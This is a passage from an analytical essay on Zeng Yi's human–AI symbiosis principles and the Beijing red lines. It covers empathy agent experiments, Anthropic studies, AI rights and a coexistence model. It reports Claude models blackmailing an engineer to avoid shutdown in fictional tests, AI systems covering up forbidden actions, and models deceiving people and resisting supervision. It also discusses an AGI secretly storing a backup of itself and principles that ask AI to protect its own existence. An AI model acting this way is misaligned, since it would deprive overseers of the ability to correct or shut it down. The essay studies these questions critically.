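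In the main test, the agent loses one point for each step and gains ten for reaching its own goal, but it can make a detour to rescue its partner. The researchers varied its empathy by inhibiting some of its emotion neurons. With empathy at 95%, the trained agent rescued its partner in every episode. At 70% it did so in five to nine episodes out of ten, at 45% in three to six, and at 20% or below in none. In one run without empathy, the agent went straight to its own goal four squares away, although the rescue point was only two squares away.

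The researchers note that their results agree with a human study in which more empathetic people gave more weight to others' interests. This is weak support, because the agent's design largely determined that a highly empathetic agent would put others first. The researchers defined its altruistic preference as the empathy signal's share of its total reward, and that signal grows with the empathy setting. They also deliberately gave the signal extra weight so that helping would come first.

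A second test used a game with three agents and ten snowdrifts. An agent that clears a snowdrift loses four points, but every agent then gains six. Each agent therefore benefits from clearing a snowdrift, but benefits more if another agent clears it.

| Type of agent | Average number of snowdrifts cleared |
|---|---|
| The group's agents with full empathy | 8.5 |
| Agents that share their rewards during training | 6.7 |
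| Agents with a built-in aversion to unequal rewards | 6.2 |
| Empathic DQN, which uses its own strategy to estimate how others are doing | 4.6 |
| DQN, a standard learning method that pursues only its own reward | 4.3 |
| The group's agents with no empathy | 0.3 |

The first and last rows show that the empathy signal makes a large difference within the group's own network. But without empathy, the group's agents did far worse than the purely selfish DQN, even though each cleared snowdrift would have brought them a net gain of two points. The networks evidently differ in more than empathy, and this may affect the other comparisons between methods too.

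When the researchers paired agents with different settings, an agent set to 75% empathy did less work if its partner was fully empathetic, leaving more of the snow to that partner. It went back to clearing snow reliably when its partner did almost nothing.

Zhao and colleagues also tested what happens when someone takes advantage of the agent's empathy. They gave it a partner that, when safe, could fake distress with a 50% probability. Over ten trials the agent made 124 useful rescues, but it fell for 63 false alarms and reached its own goal only four times, which suggests that people could exploit an empathetic machine. The researchers then let the agent compare the partner's apparent distress with the partner's surroundings, a simple form of perspective-taking. After that it fell for no false alarms and reached its goal in all ten trials. They acknowledge that the deception was easy to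 detect, but the result supports their claim that emotional empathy needs to be combined with theory of mind.

Finally, the group tried the model on two small humanoid robots. One had learned to associate "pain" with someone bending its arm by force, and it called out "Stop it!" when a person bent the other robot's arm. It received the other robot's joint signals directly, so it didn't have to recognise an injury by sight.

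### The child in the vat

Tong's experiment concentrates on theory of mind. In a well-known Chinese story, the young Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) turns this story into a game on a seven-by-five grid. The agent gains one point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 points for each step. It gets no points for rescuing anyone or for leaving vats unbroken.

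The agent takes these things into account through a kind of imagination. The program creates 30 imaginary versions of the grid, each with random rewards, and the agent uses its experience in the real grid to estimate how much it could earn in each one. Before acting, it compares these estimates with what it could earn if it did nothing. Breaking a vat is permanent, so the agent could no longer earn any reward that depends on the vat being whole, and it counts this loss as damage.

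The agent then makes the same comparison from the other person's position. Someone inside a vat can't go anywhere, so freeing them makes many more rewards available. The agent knows how bad this position is because it too gets stuck if it enters a vat. It combines the results as follows:

Total reward = (task reward − α × damage + β × benefit to the other) ÷ ((α + β) ÷ 2)

The designers choose α and β, which determine how heavily the agent weighs damage and the other person's interests relative to the task. The agent behaved much the same over a wide range of values, but when both were as low as one, it could break empty vats to take a shortcut.

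The random rewards partly solve the problem with the golden rule, because the agent tries to improve others' ability to pursue whatever goals they have, rather than assuming they share its own. The idea is appealing, but more freedom isn't always better for someone. A toddler beside a busy road, for example, has more options but is less safe when nobody is holding its hand.

Tong and colleagues tested six layouts. For five of them, the table compares an agent that learned only from the task reward with one that used the full method.

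| Layout | What the researchers measured | Task reward only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty vat on the shortest route | Vats left whole | 4% | 99% |
| "C-shape" layout with empty vats | Vats left whole | 50% | 67% |
| Person in a vat on the shortest route | Rescues | 99% | 99.8% |
| Person in a vat off to the side | Rescues | 0% | 99.8% |
| Person in a vat that is best reached by a detour | Rescues | 4% | 99.7% |

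Even the selfish agent rescued the person almost every time when the occupied vat was on the shortest route, so the layouts that required a detour are much better evidence of concern for others. Empathic DQN, the older method that also appeared in the snowdrift game, did poorly in those layouts.

In the last layout, a blow would break every vat next to the agent, so the agent took a longer route to free the person without also breaking an empty vat. It did about as well there with the empathy term alone. The damage penalty mattered when nobody was trapped, because without it the agent almost always broke the empty vat on the shortest route. With the damage penalty but no empathy term, the agent almost never rescued anyone.

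The researchers write that the agent avoids smashing vats when nobody is inside. Their figures for the C-shape layout don't fully support this, since on average only two-thirds of the vats survived.

### From small grids to superintelligence

Both studies show that a simple agent can help others even when helping leaves it worse off, without a separate reward for each good deed. They don't test super co-alignment's most important claim, that early empathy will last as an AI becomes far more capable. These agents couldn't alter their own reward systems, mislead their designers or persuade anyone to change the rules. A more relevant experiment would give a weak agent empathy, train it until it was much stronger at a task in which helping left it worse off, and then see whether it still helped.

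It is also doubtful whether the agents have a self in Zeng's sense. He denies that chatbots have one, although they write "I". The rescue agent has a history of its own states and some neurons that its designers call emotional. If this is enough for a self, a chatbot with a memory and some record of its internal states might also qualify. If not, the experiments don't test the first stage of intrinsic alignment.

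Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't require the agent to understand human morality and that their game is still too simple. They are considering large language models in later work for their "comprehension", which Zeng says such models lack.

### Does good character carry over in large models?

Work on large language models gives better evidence about whether good conduct extends to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional tests in which Anthropic's Claude models sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, which reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values brought the rate down to about 3%.

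A different set of examples, in which the AI gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked just as well with far less text. The resulting model also did better in a broader audit than models trained on imitations of the test. In another experiment, the researchers used stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

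These results support Zeng's view that an AI should learn reasons as well as rules. But the models learned these reasons from text, without first being given a body, pain or a sense of self. If this is a form of intrinsic alignment, the stages that Zeng's group proposes may be unnecessary.

Zeng could reply that the models have only learned to play a good character. Some findings fit this. Before the new training, one Claude model misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models described "Claude's" beliefs differently from their own.

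Some evidence also supports starting early. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents about intended conduct they had learned from beforehand. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of the constitution documents survived a later round of reinforcement learning. But that round also aimed to make the model harmless, so it was an easy test. Zeng's theory requires good character to survive training that rewards power or success by any means.

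Lindsey is less optimistic. In December 2026 he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentioned incidents in which Claude and other systems aimed cyberattacks at real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

The two Anthropic accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues reported how the most successful of many training methods performed on a limited set of tests. Lindsey's judgement is probably the better guide to how far developers can rely on such training, since it also reflects failures outside those tests. Kutasov and colleagues themselves say they can't rule out situations in which even a much-improved Claude model would choose to do something catastrophic. An AI that passed every such test would still need the outside oversight that Zeng's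 group recommends, and its results would not make it safe for overseers to relax their limits.

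## Where the two commitments could conflict

If overseers can't safely relax the limits they place on an AI system, they may one day have to switch off one that Zeng would count as a living member of society. Suppose an AGI manages a city's water supply. It has twice changed the pressure in the mains, and inspectors can't explain why. Nobody has been harmed, but the regulator orders the water company to switch it off. The AGI doesn't resist, but it asks the engineers to save a copy of it first.

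### Switching off a member of society

The 2023 principles from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance include a clause on "existence protection", which seems to conflict with the red lines as follows:

1. AGI and superintelligence "need to protect their existence", unless they break the law and a legal decision ends it.
2. Humans can enforce red lines only if they can stop any system that might cross one, including a system that has broken no law.
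3. Deleting an AGI ends its existence.
4. A law-abiding AGI would therefore have to protect itself against something that humans must be able to do.

The water AGI is in this position. The exception in the principles covers AIs that have committed an offence, but the regulator is acting as a precaution. Under the Beijing statement, precaution is enough reason to act, because developers bear the burden of proof.

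Zeng could point out that the principles also require AGI to obey laws and other constraints, so it would have to accept a law that let regulators switch off suspect systems. This is a good reply, but it depends on legislators passing such a law. Without one, the limits on self-protection are loose, since the clause only forbids an AI to endanger the *existence* of humans or other intelligent beings. An AGI that secretly stored a backup of itself on a rented server would endanger nobody's existence. The principles on trust and transparency count against the secrecy, but not against the backup. Yet the red line on copying, which covers exact copies, forbids the backup that the principles seem to require.

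If the water AGI openly asked engineers to store a copy of it and they agreed, this wouldn't cross the red line on copying, which allows copies that humans approve and help to make. A stored copy would also make switching the system off less drastic. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) distinguishes an off-switch, which suspends a system and saves its weights and current state, from a kill-switch, which destroys it. The paper argues that even if American courts recognised some future AI as a natural person with a right to continued existence, the law would still allow a mandatory off-switch. Courts could treat suspension like quarantine, involuntary commitment or pre-trial detention, in which the state restricts someone's liberty to protect the public. This comparison fits the water AGI well, because the regulator suspects a danger but hasn't proved an offence. The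 paper adds that digital systems already pause between clock cycles, so a suspension is only a longer pause.

Detention needs review, however. Alexander and Simon make their off-switch subject to periodic or continual safety checks, but the symbiosis principles contain no such procedure. If the inspectors never found the fault and nobody ever ran the copy again, the AGI would hardly be better off than if the engineers had deleted it. Storage would also burden humans, since a thief could run the copy and the company would have to guard it for as long as it existed.

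*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) says that a strong refusal to be deleted does not prove that a system has a self or any welfare, and that researchers should avoid giving systems an incentive to show distress or argue for their own preservation. Engineers would create that incentive if they kept only the AIs that asked to be kept. The paper also advises researchers to minimise irreversible edits and deletion. Companies could follow this advice without rewarding pleas by storing every advanced system they retire.

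Groups of AIs are a harder case. Under the principle of respect for life, humans should not threaten the survival of AGI and superintelligence as groups for their own benefit, unless those groups pose "an extreme existential risk" to humans. The Beijing red lines set a much lower threshold, since they include cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses. If every AGI shared a flaw that could lead it to cause blackouts and kill thousands of people, but not to end humanity, the red lines would justify stopping all of them even though the principle would protect them as a group.

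Humans could still suspend all of these AGIs and keep copies, which arguably leaves the group alive. The two texts are therefore compatible on suspension, provided the law lets humans suspend an AI that has done nothing wrong. They conflict on permanent deletion, because deleting all of the AGIs would break the principle.

### A partner that improves itself

Suppose the engineers store the copy but can't find the fault, and the AGI had offered before the shutdown to find and correct it in the copy. The company would be tempted to accept. But an AI that corrects itself is close to one that improves itself, and the premises for a conflict are easy to find in two texts that both Zeng and Yang put their names to:

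1. The IDAIS signatories ruled out any AI that can improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
2. Zeng and colleagues want AI that can "automatically reconstruct safety boundaries", partly through what they call self-evolution.
3. An AI that rebuilds the boundaries on its own conduct is changing itself, probably in ways that count as improvement.
4. An AI built to the 2025 plan would therefore cross the Beijing line.

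One possible answer is that the plan also keeps the final decision in human hands, so the AGI would only propose a correction. Engineers would test it on an isolated copy and install it themselves, supplying both approval and assistance. This would work, though it stretches the word "automatically". The engineers would also have to understand the correction well enough to give meaningful approval, but they wanted the AGI's help because they didn't understand the fault.

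A further difficulty is that the principles forbid any member of the society to deprive another of its interest in "autonomous choices and development" because of its level of intelligence. Yet humans would be free to augment themselves, and AGI would even have a duty to help them, while AGI would need human permission to develop at all. Zeng could defend the difference by saying that the ban is a response to danger, not intelligence. With the water AGI, humans can point to an unexplained fault. But if a superintelligence had behaved perfectly, the danger would lie mainly in its intelligence, and this defence would be much weaker.

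A limit on self-improvement doesn't by itself rule out partnership. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AGIs certain legal rights along with duties, which might include a ban on directly improving their own capabilities without human oversight. Penalties would depend on how much a breach helped the AI become ungovernable, since it might not have done any harm yet. AIs might also have to log their use of computing power and share copies of their weights with regulators. An AI could accept these duties and still benefit from the arrangement, much as banks accept inspections in return for a licence.

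The 2025 paper's wording on self-improvement therefore conflicts with the Beijing line, but its authors could fix this by replacing automatic changes with approved ones. That fix would be harder to apply to superintelligence. Humans can't really assist with changes they can't follow, so the Beijing line would hold their AI partner at a level they understand. Someone who values the AI's development as well as its safety would have to regard that as a loss.

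### Shared laws and the last word

The two commitments could also conflict if a legislature were deciding how long companies must store suspended AIs. Under the symbiosis principles, AGIs should take part in writing this law, even though it is about them. Helping to write the limits on themselves would give them a form of power, and the Beijing signatories ruled out AI that acts to increase its power "unduly". Zeng and colleagues also want a human to make the final decision, which is incompatible with giving AIs a full share in making the law.

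Zeng could reply that influence gained through an open and lawful procedure isn't undue. Companies comment on the rules that will bind them, and prisoners can petition for better conditions, without anyone calling it a seizure of power. This reply seems right as long as AGIs only give evidence and human legislators vote.

Giving AIs votes would raise a different problem, because software can be copied. In a city with one million human voters, an AGI that ran as two million copies would have a majority. The red line on copying would prevent this by letting humans decide the number of copies, but humans would then also decide how many votes the AIs had, so the AIs would have little reason to regard voting as a share in power.

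A superintelligence might not need votes to determine what a legislature decides. If legislators could no longer check its arguments, they might approve whatever it recommended, making the final human decision a formality. This could happen without deception or any single act that an inspector could call undue.

Human authority and shared law-making would be easier to reconcile if some rules were exempt from joint decisions. Germany's constitution, for example, bars parliament from amending certain principles, including human dignity, however large the majority. The "inviolable red lines" in the 2025 paper could work this way, with humans and AI making most laws together but only humans able to change the red lines. The paper doesn't propose such a division. It also doesn't mention any point at which humans would no longer have the final say, even though its ultimate aim is shared values.

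Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs done to them, but they suggest that regulators might bar AIs from investing in political influence or weapons. The water AGI could then pay a firm to store its copy, but it couldn't fund a campaign for a law requiring storage. Their proposal is more cautious about politics than Zeng's principles and more generous about economics, since the principles never mention property or contracts. An AI could therefore have enforceable rights without a share in government. Zeng's version conflicts with the red lines only if the AI's share in government becomes binding.

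### Building the partner in the first place

Nobody would have to decide what to do with the water AGI if nobody had built it. Zeng's texts seem to give opposite advice on whether to build such systems:

1. The symbiosis principles call on designers to create AI with successively higher levels of consciousness, as a step towards AGI and superintelligence.
2. Under the Beijing statement, developers must first show that their systems will not cross the red lines.
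3. Zeng himself sees no practical way yet to make superintelligence safe enough.
4. He therefore recommends working towards something that, for now, his own signature would forbid anyone to build.

Someone can want a kind of AI eventually and still oppose building it today, just as a doctor can work on a vaccine and refuse to inject anyone before the trials are over. The principles require creators to verify a mind they make, so creators who can't do that yet have good reason to wait. On this reading, Zeng could even support the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

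This reply works better for superintelligence than for the steps towards it. If the water AGI is an unconscious tool, the company can delete it without wronging it. If its designers followed the principles and made it conscious, it has some claim to survive, and deleting it to enforce the red lines does some moral harm. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, write that AI development should avoid both creating unaligned AI that threatens humanity and mistreating AI that merits moral consideration. The simplest way to avoid mistreating such AI is not to build it. Making AI conscious makes sense only if it also makes AI much safer, which Zeng's principles assume but nobody has shown.

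If humans stop developing AGI before anyone builds a conscious one, they take nothing away from any existing machine. Once a group of conscious AGIs exists, the principle of respect for life protects it except in cases of extreme existential risk. People who accept that principle should therefore be slower to create AGI than people who think they can delete it whenever they like.

Alexander and Simon avoid this problem by separating the question of whether to build such systems from the question of what the law should do if somebody does. They neither advocate nor oppose building them, and they suggest treating a ban as plan A and their own work as plan B. Most of the symbiosis principles would also work as a plan B, which makes them compatible with a halt. The clause on artificial consciousness is the exception, because it would have designers create the situation that the other clauses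 are supposed to manage. It should probably wait until it is possible to give the demonstration that the Beijing signatories demanded.

### Control now, partnership later

Zeng and colleagues have a more general answer to these conflicts, which is to apply the symbiosis values only once AI reaches AGI or superintelligence. Humans would control today's AI as a tool and live with later AI as a partner, so the two sets of rules would never apply to the same system.

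The answer works for present-day chatbots, which Zeng thinks nobody owes a continued existence. It fails for the water AGI, because the Beijing red lines cover every AI system, with no exception for living AI. The signatories also warned that the risks could "increase greatly" as AI approaches or surpasses human intelligence. They evidently had advanced systems in mind, so if control ended when partnership began, the red lines would stop applying just as the risks increased.

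Neither text says who would decide when an AI has become a partner. The water AGI's survival could depend on that decision. It is alive by Zeng's 2023 definition, but his 2026 description treats an AGI as a tool, which the company could delete like any other program. The company would have a financial reason to call it a tool, while the AGI, if it wanted to survive, would have a reason to appear to be more than that. A regulator would have to decide which it was without an agreed test for life or consciousness.

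A promise of later partnership may also be hard to believe. Salib and Goldstein describe a "Thucydides Trap", in which a party that is stronger now but expects to become weaker has a reason to strike first. Humans who expected AI to overtake them might keep postponing the partnership, or destroy the AI while they still could. An AI that foresaw this would have less reason to wait. Humans also couldn't be sure that an AI that cooperated while it was weak would keep cooperating once it was strong.

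For this reason Salib and Goldstein favour granting rights too early over granting them too late. Humans who make a concession to a weak AI give something up without being forced to, which is better evidence of good faith than a concession to a powerful one. They admit that society might find early rights hard to withdraw, but they expect people to unite against AIs that had done something frightening. Routine storage of retired systems could be a modest first concession. Some partnership would then begin during the period of control, which the simple two-stage plan doesn't allow for.

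Zeng's plan would be stronger if it named a decision-maker and conditions. A country that wants to join the European Union has to meet published criteria, and every existing member has to agree. A public body could similarly grant an AI one freedom at a time, after tests, and keep the power to take it back. Alexander and Simon fill part of the gap, since they would leave disputes over suspension to legal procedure and discuss criteria for personhood that include sentience and the capacity for self-governance. But such a system would keep the red lines in force throughout, so control would continue after partnership began. That seems a better way to reconcile Zeng's commitments than having one replace the other.

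### Do rights make AI safer or harder to control?

Philosophers, lawyers and AI developers elsewhere are having a similar argument about AI welfare and AI rights. Long, Sebo and Sims (2025) hold that AI safety and AI welfare may be in tension. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) describes the worry that standard safety practices would be ethically fraught if models had interests. Many safety tests, for example, deceive a model about its situation. The literature review *AI Welfare* reports that Long and his co-authors consider the tension "moderately strong" and want an approach that takes both concerns into account.

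Inspectors might, for instance, tell the water AGI that it will be deleted in an hour, to see whether it tries to escape. This would be a useful test of the red line on copying, but it would be cruel to a conscious being. It would also be hard to reconcile with the symbiosis principles, which say that humans and AI should not "fool" one another because of differences in intelligence. Zeng could argue that the inspectors' motive is safety, but it is hard to see how the mutual trust he wants would develop if they ran such tests regularly.

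Designers might try to avoid the problem by building AI that enjoys serving people and doesn't mind being switched off. *AI Welfare* notes that several recent papers find this solution problematic in itself. Zeng can't adopt it anyway, because his principles require AGI to protect its own existence.

In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), Microsoft's AI chief, Suleyman, says he thinks concern for welfare is itself the danger. He objects to Anthropic training Claude on a constitution that treats the model's moral status as uncertain. He thinks a system that learns it may be conscious and may have rights will act as if it is entitled to freedoms and protections, and that controlling it "may well be impossible". TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reports that he later made a similar case on a podcast.

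Zeng would agree with Suleyman that present-day AI has no feelings, but Suleyman wants it to stay that way, while Zeng wants designers to give it a self. If Suleyman is right, the clause on existence protection is among the worst things an AI could learn from, because it would teach a powerful system that it ought to preserve itself. Alexander and Simon list Yoshua Bengio, a convenor of IDAIS, among those who share the worry that rights would interfere with switching AI off, so someone can evidently support red lines and regard AI rights as a threat to them.

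Suleyman's mechanism is plausible, but Kutasov and colleagues found that a model blackmailed less after they trained it partly on documents about Claude's constitution, which is some evidence against him. Their experiments didn't isolate the effect of the passages about moral status, so they don't settle the matter. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* gives a reason not to ignore welfare altogether, arguing that welfare-like states affect what a model does whether or not it is conscious. It also argues that a history of rejection can lower a model's sense of how it is doing in a way that predicts safety-relevant behaviour. Developers could monitor such states without teaching a model that it has rights.

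Salib and Goldstein go further and argue that some AGI rights would make humans safer, though not the one the water AGI asks for. They model humans and an AGI with conflicting goals as players in a game. Each can attack the other or leave it alone, and each gets a score for how well it does.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
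| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 in peace. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a threat of punishment doesn't help, because the AI already expects humans to destroy it.

A right against deletion can improve matters a little, because humans would then exploit the AI instead of destroying it. In the paper's example, an AI that obeys gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI prefers 1,500 to the 1,000 it would get by attacking, and humans prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone, so there is a kind of peace. But this depends on the payoffs. If a successful one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile. That would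 leave them with less than 3,000, so they would no longer want to exploit the AI, and if they left it alone, it would do better by attacking them. Humans might also cancel the right later, and the AI would know this.

Storing a copy requires little of humans, so the water AGI could believe this promise more readily than most. But the AGI would also gain little, at least in this model, where an AI cares about achieving its goals, because a copy that nobody runs achieves none of them. Salib and Goldstein make a similar point about a company that is not allowed to delete an AI but gives nearly all its computers to a successor.

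They put more hope in trade. In a simplified version of their game, a side that attacks gets 10 if the other doesn't attack, while peaceful trade brings each side 4 per round. Three rounds of trade bring each side 12, more than the 10 from attacking, so both have a reason to keep trading. The water AGI might manage the mains in exchange for computing time, and use some of what it earned to pay for its own storage. Enforceable contracts would make such small deals possible, but they couldn't stop an all-out war, because the winner might leave no court to enforce them. Both sides might also still attack, because each will strike if it expects the other to.

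The argument works only for moderately powerful AIs. An AI with nothing to fear from a war with humans and nothing to gain from trading with them would have no reason to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein write that if the first AI humans consider for rights is that powerful, "We are dead either way." They also accept that a moderately powerful AI might use its rights to become that powerful, so they want AIs to have duties against self-improvement. Their proposal therefore supports combining rights with something like the red lines, but it is least useful to Zeng for superintelligence, which he particularly wants as a partner.

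### A mathematical model of conditional partnership

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, tries to show mathematically when partnership and control can support each other. The author, who works at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, calls the idea "conditional mutualism under governance". In nature, mutualism is a relationship that benefits two species, such as bees and flowers, and it can break down if one side begins to exploit the other. The model gives society a coexistence score:

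J = αS + βU + γR + δD − λC

S stands for safety, U for mutual benefit, R for reversibility, D for AI's freedom to develop and C for conflict. The Greek letters are weights that set how much each one counts. Every human and AI has a level of physical viability, trust and social legitimacy, and every AI also has a level of development. If x is the list of all these levels, it changes over time as follows:

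dx/dt = b − Ax − νx³

Here b is support from outside, and the cubed term, which applies to each level separately, acts as a brake on runaway growth. The matrix A combines the forces that hold the system back with those that drive it on:

A = Q + γG + λK − δM

Q stands for self-regulation, G for governance that discourages irreversible escalation, K for penalties on conflict, and M for the way humans and AI reinforce each other. (The paper uses δ as the weight on M, although mutual benefit has the weight β in the formula for J.)

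Chakraborty proves that if A is positive definite, which roughly means that restraint outweighs reinforcement in every direction, society has a single equilibrium and moves towards it from any starting point. Stronger governance makes this condition easier to meet. The paper also contains a proof that some equilibrium always exists, but that proof needs the cubic brake on every variable, and the model has it only for AI development. The result for a positive definite A doesn't need the brake on every variable.

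A stable equilibrium isn't necessarily a good one. Without the cubic brake, a single variable that follows dx/dt = b − ax, where a is restraint, settles at b/a. If b = 1, it settles at 2 when a = 0.5 and at 0.5 when a = 2. More restraint makes the system steadier but can leave everyone with less.

The simulations use a simpler, four-variable system and show a similar trade-off. Their "coexistence index" is high when humans, AI and governance all do well and conflict is low. The index was 0.991 with moderate governance. It was 0.320 with no governance, which led to AI domination, and 0.352 with excessive governance, which prevented domination but suppressed AI's development.

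Chakraborty also ran the model from 1,225 combinations of initial AI development and initial governance. Of these, 52.5% ended in coexistence, 40.5% in AI domination and 7% in a state in which both sides gained little. These percentages depend on the range of starting points and on invented parameters, so they are not real-world probabilities. Since different starting points led to different outcomes, the condition that guarantees a single equilibrium can't hold in the simulated system. The initial level of AI development mattered most, and high levels usually led to AI domination. Within the model, this supports Zeng's view that the early period is decisive.

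Most importantly, the model assumes that society always moves in the direction that raises J, the score humans and AI share. In the model, humans and AI may conflict, but neither pursues a separate goal at the expense of J, and neither can pretend to cooperate. Red lines exist largely because a real AI might do both. Chakraborty acknowledges that the model doesn't yet capture hidden information or adversarial misrepresentation, and that it leaves open the moral status of advanced AI.

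Reversibility is more useful for the water AGI than the equations are. Chakraborty applies it to what AI does, so that people can pause or undo an action they turn out to be wrong about. The engineers who store a copy before switching off the AGI would be applying the same rule to their own actions.

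## How far other Chinese scholars share the combination

Zeng is not the only researcher in China to combine the two ideas. Chakraborty, who works in Shanghai, makes partnership conditional on governance, and a group at Fudan University has also tried to combine them. But many of Zeng's colleagues hold only one. Ya-Qin Zhang and Andrew Yao, who signed red-line statements, mostly talk about control, while several philosophers recommend symbiosis but are not on the CAIS or Beijing lists. These are a handful of authors, and three of the papers discussed below appeared in the same philosophy journal, so they don't represent Chinese opinion as a whole.

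### Partner or subordinate?

Ya-Qin Zhang signed both the extinction statement and the Beijing red lines. In *人工智能发展的一些观点* ("Some Views on the Development of AI"), dated June 2024, he recommends treating every robot as a "subordinate" attached to a person, a company or another legal entity. Robots would have no standing of their own. If a delivery robot knocked somebody over, for example, the victim would know whom to hold responsible.

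Zhang also repeats the Beijing red lines on self-copying and power seeking almost word for word. In another 2024 text, published by Tsinghua AIR, the institute he founded, he compares the risk from AI to nuclear weapons and pandemics. He wants governments to be able to immediately shut down any system that crosses a red line, along with all its copies. Unlike Zeng, he makes no allowance for a machine's interest in continuing to run.

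Zhang's own demands don't closely match the statement he signed, though. The Beijing signatories asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Two weeks later, he told a forum in the same city that developers should spend 10% of their funds on studying risk, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news service. He repeated the figure in June, saying "10% or more".

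Zhang sometimes sounds more like Zeng. In his 2025 editorial *抓住人工智能大机遇* ("Seize the Great Opportunity of AI"), he expects AI to change from a "tool" into an "intelligent partner". But he is describing what AI agents will be able to do, such as plan for themselves and adapt to their surroundings, and he also warns that models deceive people, escape constraints and resist human supervision. In an interview with the *Global Times*, he imagines that each person may have ten robots a few decades from now, including chat companions, secretaries and drivers. He could call such machines partners and still expect humans to give all the orders.

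Zhang wants AI to be kind as well as capable, and he thinks that in 50 or 100 years it may produce a new form of life that fuses silicon with carbon and makes people in some sense "superhuman". Such people would resemble the augmented humans in Zeng's society, but the machine would be part of the person rather than a separate member of society with claims of its own. Zhang is therefore a fairly clear case of someone who supports red lines without believing in symbiosis as Zeng means it.

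It is harder to tell whether Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and co-founder of IDAIS, favors human–AI symbiosis. He has warned that AI could pose existential risks and that large models will deceive people once they are intelligent enough. That is a good reason for a red line on deception, but it doesn't show what he thinks of partnership with AI. His signature in London is even less informative. According to Tsinghua AIR, the scientists there warned that groups with little technical skill could acquire some of the cyberattack methods of states within a year. That warning is about human attackers, so a person could sign it whether they looked forward to living with superintelligence or wanted nobody ever to build it.

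### Huang Tiejun's hopes for superior machines

Huang Tiejun, chairman of BAAI and another Beijing signatory, is closer to Zeng. Logogram's newsletter article *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes a 2015 essay in which Huang argued that nothing fundamental prevents people from building a "super brain" that surpasses their own. He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than humans and that people could merge into its more magnificent evolution. He conceded that he might be too optimistic and that it remained to be seen whether people would meet "angels or devils".

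Six years later Huang helped write a much more guarded paper, on which he and the computer scientist Gao Wen are the last two of seven authors. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2021) traces the danger of AGI to three sources: people can't interpret the models, the algorithms and hardware are unreliable, and nobody can control an autonomous consciousness. It proposes assessing an AGI by its abilities, motives and behaviour. Researchers would make models interpretable, standardise the technology and strictly limit an AGI's basic values. Once AGI was in use, its operators would guard against human misuse, select its motives and give it human values.

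In this plan, values pass only from humans to machines, as they do in the alignment methods that Zeng criticises. Liu and colleagues also treat machine consciousness as a source of danger, while Zeng wants designers to create it. Logogram points out, however, that elsewhere in the paper they want AGI to develop a human-like consciousness. They also recommend evolutionary algorithms for instilling human values, then decide that this would be extremely difficult and that only whole-brain emulation would work. Gao's name on the paper is evidence that he takes the risks of AGI seriously, but it is weak evidence of his other views.

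According to Logogram, Huang signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, yet he has also described AGI as the "guardian" and "expander" of human civilisation, which would spread into space while humans watched over the earth. When an interviewer asked him whether advancing AI and making it safe contradicted each other, he answered that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it is sharp. This fits badly with the Beijing statement he signed, because some of its red lines forbid certain kinds of AI altogether. For example, an AI able to improve itself without human approval would cross one of them however good the defences were.

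Huang also combines hope for superior machines with support for limits, and wrote about such machines well before Zeng published his symbiosis principles. But Huang hopes for machines that act as guardians, looking after people who owe them little and have little say. Zeng wants a society in which humans and machines both have duties and both help make the rules.

### Value symbiosis in place of alignment

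Xia (2025), in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes "value symbiosis" as an alternative to aligning AI with human values. Xia, a philosopher at Beijing Normal University, argues roughly as follows:

1. An AI can do what people want only if it grasps what they leave unsaid.
2. Much of this common sense is practical skill that nobody has written down and that people learn through their bodies.
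3. An AI that learns from text or human ratings therefore can't fully acquire it.
4. To acquire it, an AI would need a fragile body of its own and a stake in keeping that body going.
5. Such an AI would form its own values, which might be hostile to humans.
6. Since humans couldn't simply write its values for it, they would have to find a way to live with them.

Xia illustrates the difficulty with a story from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot must fetch a battery from a room that contains a time bomb. It pulls out the trolley holding both, and the bomb explodes. An improved robot works out the consequences of each action, but the bomb goes off while it is still considering whether moving the trolley would change the colour of the room. A third robot tries to sort relevant consequences from irrelevant ones and also runs out of time. Xia thinks humans rarely get stuck like this, because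 they know from their bodily needs what matters.

This part of the argument is weaker now than when Xia submitted the paper in March 2024, because language models have since become much better at working out unstated intentions, even though they have no bodies. A current model given Dennett's instructions would very probably ask about the bomb. The proposed solution is also dangerous, since a machine with a stake in its own survival has a reason to resist shutdown. A reader who accepted the first five steps could reasonably conclude that nobody should build such a machine.

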